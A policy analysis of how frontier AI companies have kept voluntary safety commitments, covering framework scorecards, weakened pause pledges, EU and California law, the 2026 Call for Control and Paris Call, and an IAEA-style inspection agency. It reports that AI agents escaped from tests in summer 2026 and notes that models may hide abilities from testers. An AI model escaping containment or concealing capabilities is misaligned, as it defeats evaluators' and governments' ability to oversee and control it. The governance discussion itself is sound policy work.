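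The count was the same in November 2025, when *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three from China, had not kept the promise.

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, used a stricter test. It checked whether the original 16 companies had publicly met every part of the commitments by the deadline, and found that ten had not. It gave its best grade, a B−, to Anthropic and an F to six companies.

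### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company can publish a framework that commits it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would have reached 54%, so difficult science explains only part of the shortfall.

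Companies have not fully met the criteria on thresholds. Ideally, a company first states its risk tolerance, the largest chance of a given harm that it will accept. It then chooses a measurable sign that a model is approaching that level and a measurable standard that its safeguards must meet once the sign appears.

In a hypothetical example, a company accepts at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that its model helps someone kill 1,000 people. It decides that the danger begins when a third of novices can complete a certain laboratory task with the model's help. Once the model reaches that point, its safeguards must stop 999 out of every 1,000 attempts to get that help. Outsiders could check the last two figures and argue about the first.

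All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Only Anthropic gave any detail about a senior executive in charge of risk, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

Few young industries would score well against standards that nuclear power developed over decades. Stelling and colleagues also scored only the frameworks' text, so a careful company with a short document could score lower than a careless one with a long document. They worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that had helped write G42's framework, which came third. They disclosed this and published the reasons for every score.

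xAI is one example of how a company can change its own thresholds. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded on cyber tests. The final framework came out in August without those thresholds. xAI had also released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, despite promising to share evaluation results.

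Companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House before the Bletchley summit. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence from 16 companies up to the end of 2024. The companies scored 54% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

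The companies' average score for protecting model files from theft was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores don't prove that the files were badly protected, because some of the companies barely develop models and others have good reason not to describe their security in public. But the White House had created no way to check, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a company was neglecting its security or just keeping it private. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, stating what they did about each part of it and which of those actions they would not have taken without the promise.

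### The retreat from pledges to pause

The most demanding promise companies made at Seoul was that they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't control. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Some would now pause only under conditions that depended on what competitors did.

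For the index, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Grades for safety frameworks ranged from a B− for Anthropic to an F for DeepSeek and Mistral, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), which had both signed in Seoul, still had no full framework more than two years later.

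Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that view. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. These are reasons to be cautious about the grades, but they matter less for the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions of a framework.

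It is debatable whether the four companies broke the Seoul commitments. The commitments let a company change its approach if it explains why, as Anthropic did, but they make no exception for a company whose competitors are moving faster. A company that would release a model above its threshold because a rival had done so is no longer making the promise it made in Seoul.

A conditional pledge can still be useful. If the race is an assurance problem, a company that says it will pause if its rivals pause is being honest about its position. The pledge could then work if rivals made the same one and could check on each other, which they can't yet do.

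### What became of the common thresholds

Governments did not produce the proposals in time for Paris. In January 2025, the Future Society, a non-profit organisation, and its partners had urged the summit to supplement the companies' promises with concrete thresholds, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains the text that governments were to adopt there. In it, they "note the voluntary commitments" from the earlier summits but do not mention thresholds, even as future work.

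The companies' frameworks fared little better at the summit. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described how participants presented them at their own hastily organised events in hotels around Paris. France's choice of themes and the new American government explain much of this. But thresholds are also hard to write, and governments had given themselves less than nine months to do it.

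In January 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that nobody had yet published a single authoritative, universally accepted set of the thresholds described in Seoul. In September, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) identified a related problem with phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which developers use to describe help with biological weapons. The phrase identifies the right danger but gives no number, so two regulators could look at the same test result and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

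Governments could start with a provisional threshold for one kind of risk, agree on which tests count, and revise the threshold every year. Even a poor common threshold would make it clear when a company had loosened its own.

### Which promises have become law

The EU has gone furthest in turning promises into legal duties. Its AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The rules also apply to foreign companies that offer such models in the EU.

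The duties took effect in August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing the code of practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. For these companies, part of the Seoul promise is now a legal matter. Meta declined to sign the code but must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

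A California law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation.

For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the highest EU fine would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times the largest Californian fine. California's approach also gives companies a reason to be vague, because a promise of "appropriate" testing is much harder to break than a promise to test every model for 30 days. The EU reduces this problem by specifying what a framework must contain.

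| Promise | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Have a safety framework | Yes, for companies that sign the code; they give it to the AI Office | Yes, and publish it |
| Assess severe risks | Yes | The company must describe how it does so |
| Set thresholds | Each company sets its own | Each company sets its own |
| Hold back a model that is too dangerous | Signatories of the code go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable | Only if the company's framework says so |
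| Agree on thresholds with other governments | No | No |

In both places, the company still largely decides how much risk is too much. The EU can question that decision, a real change from Seoul, but has no common threshold to compare it with.

Someone also has to check whether companies keep their promises. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) sets out several ways for an outside reviewer to do this. The simplest is to grade a company directly on the promises in its framework, but reviewers may disagree about what a vague promise means. The company can instead turn each promise into specific controls. For example, "we protect our models" could become a rule that two people must approve every copy of a model's files. A reviewer can then check the records for those approvals, much as a financial auditor would.

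The law seems to have had some effect already. As American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute. Four of those five also weakened their pledges to pause, which no law had required them to make. Laws that require documentation may therefore improve the documentation without making companies more restrained. It is too early to know whether the EU's fines will change that.

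Much of the rest is still voluntary, including the G7's Hiroshima code, the White House accord of September 2026, and early access for government testers in Britain and the United States. In April 2024, three of the four major developers that had agreed at Bletchley to pre-release testing had not yet given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Anthropic and OpenAI had let the institute test new models by the end of that year, but a government can't plan around promises that companies keep late.

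### The Call for Control and the Paris Call

After AI agents escaped from tests in the summer of 2026, governments issued two new statements. The prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland headed the list of signatories to the first, which appeared on 21 September in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The list was slightly longer a day later, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

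France led the second, which companies also signed. The Élysée published its version as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Published lists of signatories differ. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Scott, 2026), dated 10 November, counts six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated the same day, names nine countries and nine companies. The additional countries are Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

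| | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| What companies should do | Adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks; support independent evaluation "where appropriate"; be able to shut models down |
| What governments should do | Coordinate standards; share reports of serious incidents; give all regions access to expertise | Help build a common evaluation framework; clarify liability; protect whistleblowers |
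| International body | UN members should explore creating one | None; signatories would explore a "cooperation mechanism" for incidents |
| Deadlines | None | None |
| Governments | 20 countries and the European Commission president on 21 September; 21 countries and the Commission on 22 September | Six or nine countries on 10 November |
| Companies | Not asked to sign | Nine or ten on 10 November, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI |
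| Notable absences | US, China, UK, France, Japan and India on 22 September | US, China, Google and Meta on 10 November |

The Call for Control is the bolder of the two, but its signatories have less power to carry it out. It asks companies for "mandatory" testing, which only governments can impose, and none of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index has its headquarters in a country that had signed by 22 September. The European Commission can still enforce the AI Act. The signatories also have influence as customers, so they could start by making outside testing a condition of their own purchases.

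The Paris Call has fewer governments but includes some of the relevant companies. Developers promise to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, which the Seoul commitments did not mention. This is a useful addition after agents escaped during tests over the summer. The signatories also mention the removal of safeguards from open models, but they only acknowledge the risk and the importance of dealing with it.

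On other points, the Paris Call is weaker than what many of the same companies had promised in Seoul. It contains no thresholds and no pledge to hold back a dangerous model. Its sentence on independent evaluation includes the qualifiers "where appropriate", "as appropriate" and "consistent with existing practices", so a company that allows little outside testing today could continue to do so. Signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this requires little of them in countries without such standards.

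More governments may still join either text. Stanciuc reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency. A shared deadline would probably add more than another list of principles. A few companies had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, but most of the 12 frameworks came out after the companies accepted a deadline there.

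### An agency modelled on the nuclear one

The Call for Control asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This proposal goes further than the framework Guterres requested in Bridgetown, which was to be neither a treaty nor regulation.

People often compare such an institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Belfield proposes one of the more detailed versions, an International AI Agency that, like the IAEA, would spread the benefits of the technology and check that countries are regulating it safely. It would grow out of the AI safety institutes, first running evaluations, then agreeing on safeguards, and only later trying out inspections of data centres.

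A second agreement, on chips, would give countries a reason to join. Only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. Belfield bases this on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and get help with civil nuclear power.

The IAEA's work depends on counting nuclear material. A country declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough that someone might be able to make a bomb, so it designs its checks to detect if that much goes missing.

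AI inspectors would have several things to count, none of which is as closely tied to the danger.

| What inspectors could check | How | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A registry with a unique number for each chip; random audits | Smuggled or unregistered chips |
| Training runs | Usage reports from data centres; signals to random chips that a busy chip can't answer in time | Smaller runs, or runs spread over many sites |
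| Test results | Repeat the developer's tests on the same model | Abilities that the testers fail to bring out or the model hides |
| Copies of a model | No reliable way | Nearly everything |

Chips are the most promising. They are mass-produced, but their supply chain is narrow. Belfield notes that many steps depend on one to three companies, while each sensitive good in the nuclear trade has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

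Belfield gives 10²⁶ calculations as a common threshold for extra scrutiny of a training run. An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second in training. Inspectors would therefore be looking for runs that use roughly 2.9 million chip-days or more, equivalent to 32,000 H100s running for 90 days.

Suppose a country has a million registered chips and has moved 32,000 of them, or 3.2%, to a hidden site. If inspectors check 100 chips chosen at random, or one in 10,000, they have about a 96% chance of finding at least one missing, because the chance that all 100 are where they should be is 0.968¹⁰⁰, or about 4%.

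But better training methods reduce the number of chips needed. If the computing required for the same abilities halved every year, a country would need only 4,000 chips after three years. The same 100 checks would then catch it only 33% of the time, and inspectors would need about 800 checks to get back to 96%, which is still manageable. Eventually, though, the hidden site would be small enough to look like any other office building, and an ordinary company could own enough chips to do the same training.

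The bigger difference is that models can be copied. An inspector can notice stolen plutonium because the stock gets smaller, but copying a model leaves the original in place. Inspectors could therefore help prevent secret training of new frontier models but do little about the spread of existing ones.

Convening states when a model crosses a threshold would be much easier to arrange than inspections. Governments would need to set the threshold and require somebody to report when a model reaches it. They could begin with the amount of computing used in training, since developers know that figure before they finish. It is a poor measure of danger, but crossing the threshold would only trigger a meeting. Governments could add thresholds for particular abilities as they agreed on tests.

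### Objections to an agency

One objection to Belfield's proposal is that it would come too late. Nuclear weapons existed for 25 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force, and Belfield accepts that his institutions might take years or decades to build. Inspections also failed at first. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites, and the extent of the programme became clear only after the Gulf War in 1991. Governments then negotiated wider access for inspectors.

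Frontier AI may not allow for that kind of slow learning. But governments could start some of the agency's work before it exists. Chip makers could begin numbering and registering their products under national law, and the EU could share what it learns from frameworks and incident reports. That work would help national regulators even if the agency were never created.

National sovereignty is a harder problem. The United States rejects global rules on AI, and both it and China would worry about foreign inspectors in data centres that also serve their armed forces. The nuclear comparison doesn't help much, because the five recognised nuclear powers never had to open their weapons programmes to the IAEA. Access to chips would give importing countries a reason to accept inspections, but the United States designs most of the best chips and China is building its own. An AI agency on the nuclear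 model could end up inspecting every country except the United States and China, which have about 90% of the largest computers.

Those two would have to accept checks for their own reasons. The United States and the Soviet Union did so in a 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's missile sites. In RUSI's commentary, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that a narrow focus on the security of the most advanced models would also be easier for Washington to accept, because it wouldn't require regulating AI across society. The agreement on an incident channel with China lends his argument some support, though it includes no inspections.

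Some people instead fear an agency that is too powerful. Whoever decides which companies may train frontier models, or which countries may buy chips, controls a technology that everyone else may come to depend on. Mistral told Axios that a few companies "deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" is a risk in itself. A few governments making that decision could pose the same risk. Countries without a frontier developer have particular reason to worry, because a chip agreement could make other countries' current lead permanent.

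Belfield replies that frontier training is so expensive that only a handful of companies and states can afford it, so power will be concentrated with or without an agency. He would like the United States and its allies to go further and train frontier models in a joint public-private project, which he thinks could be more legitimate than one run by a single company or country. His point about cost supports inspecting the few developers that exist, but it is a weaker argument for merging them, because a joint project with no serious rival would be harder to check.

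Governments could limit the danger by keeping the power to verify separate from the power to permit. The IAEA can report that a country has broken its obligations and refer serious cases to the UN Security Council, but it cannot close a reactor or punish anyone. An AI agency with the same limits could not take over the industry. It would depend on governments to act on its findings, and in the Security Council the United States and China could each veto any action against themselves.
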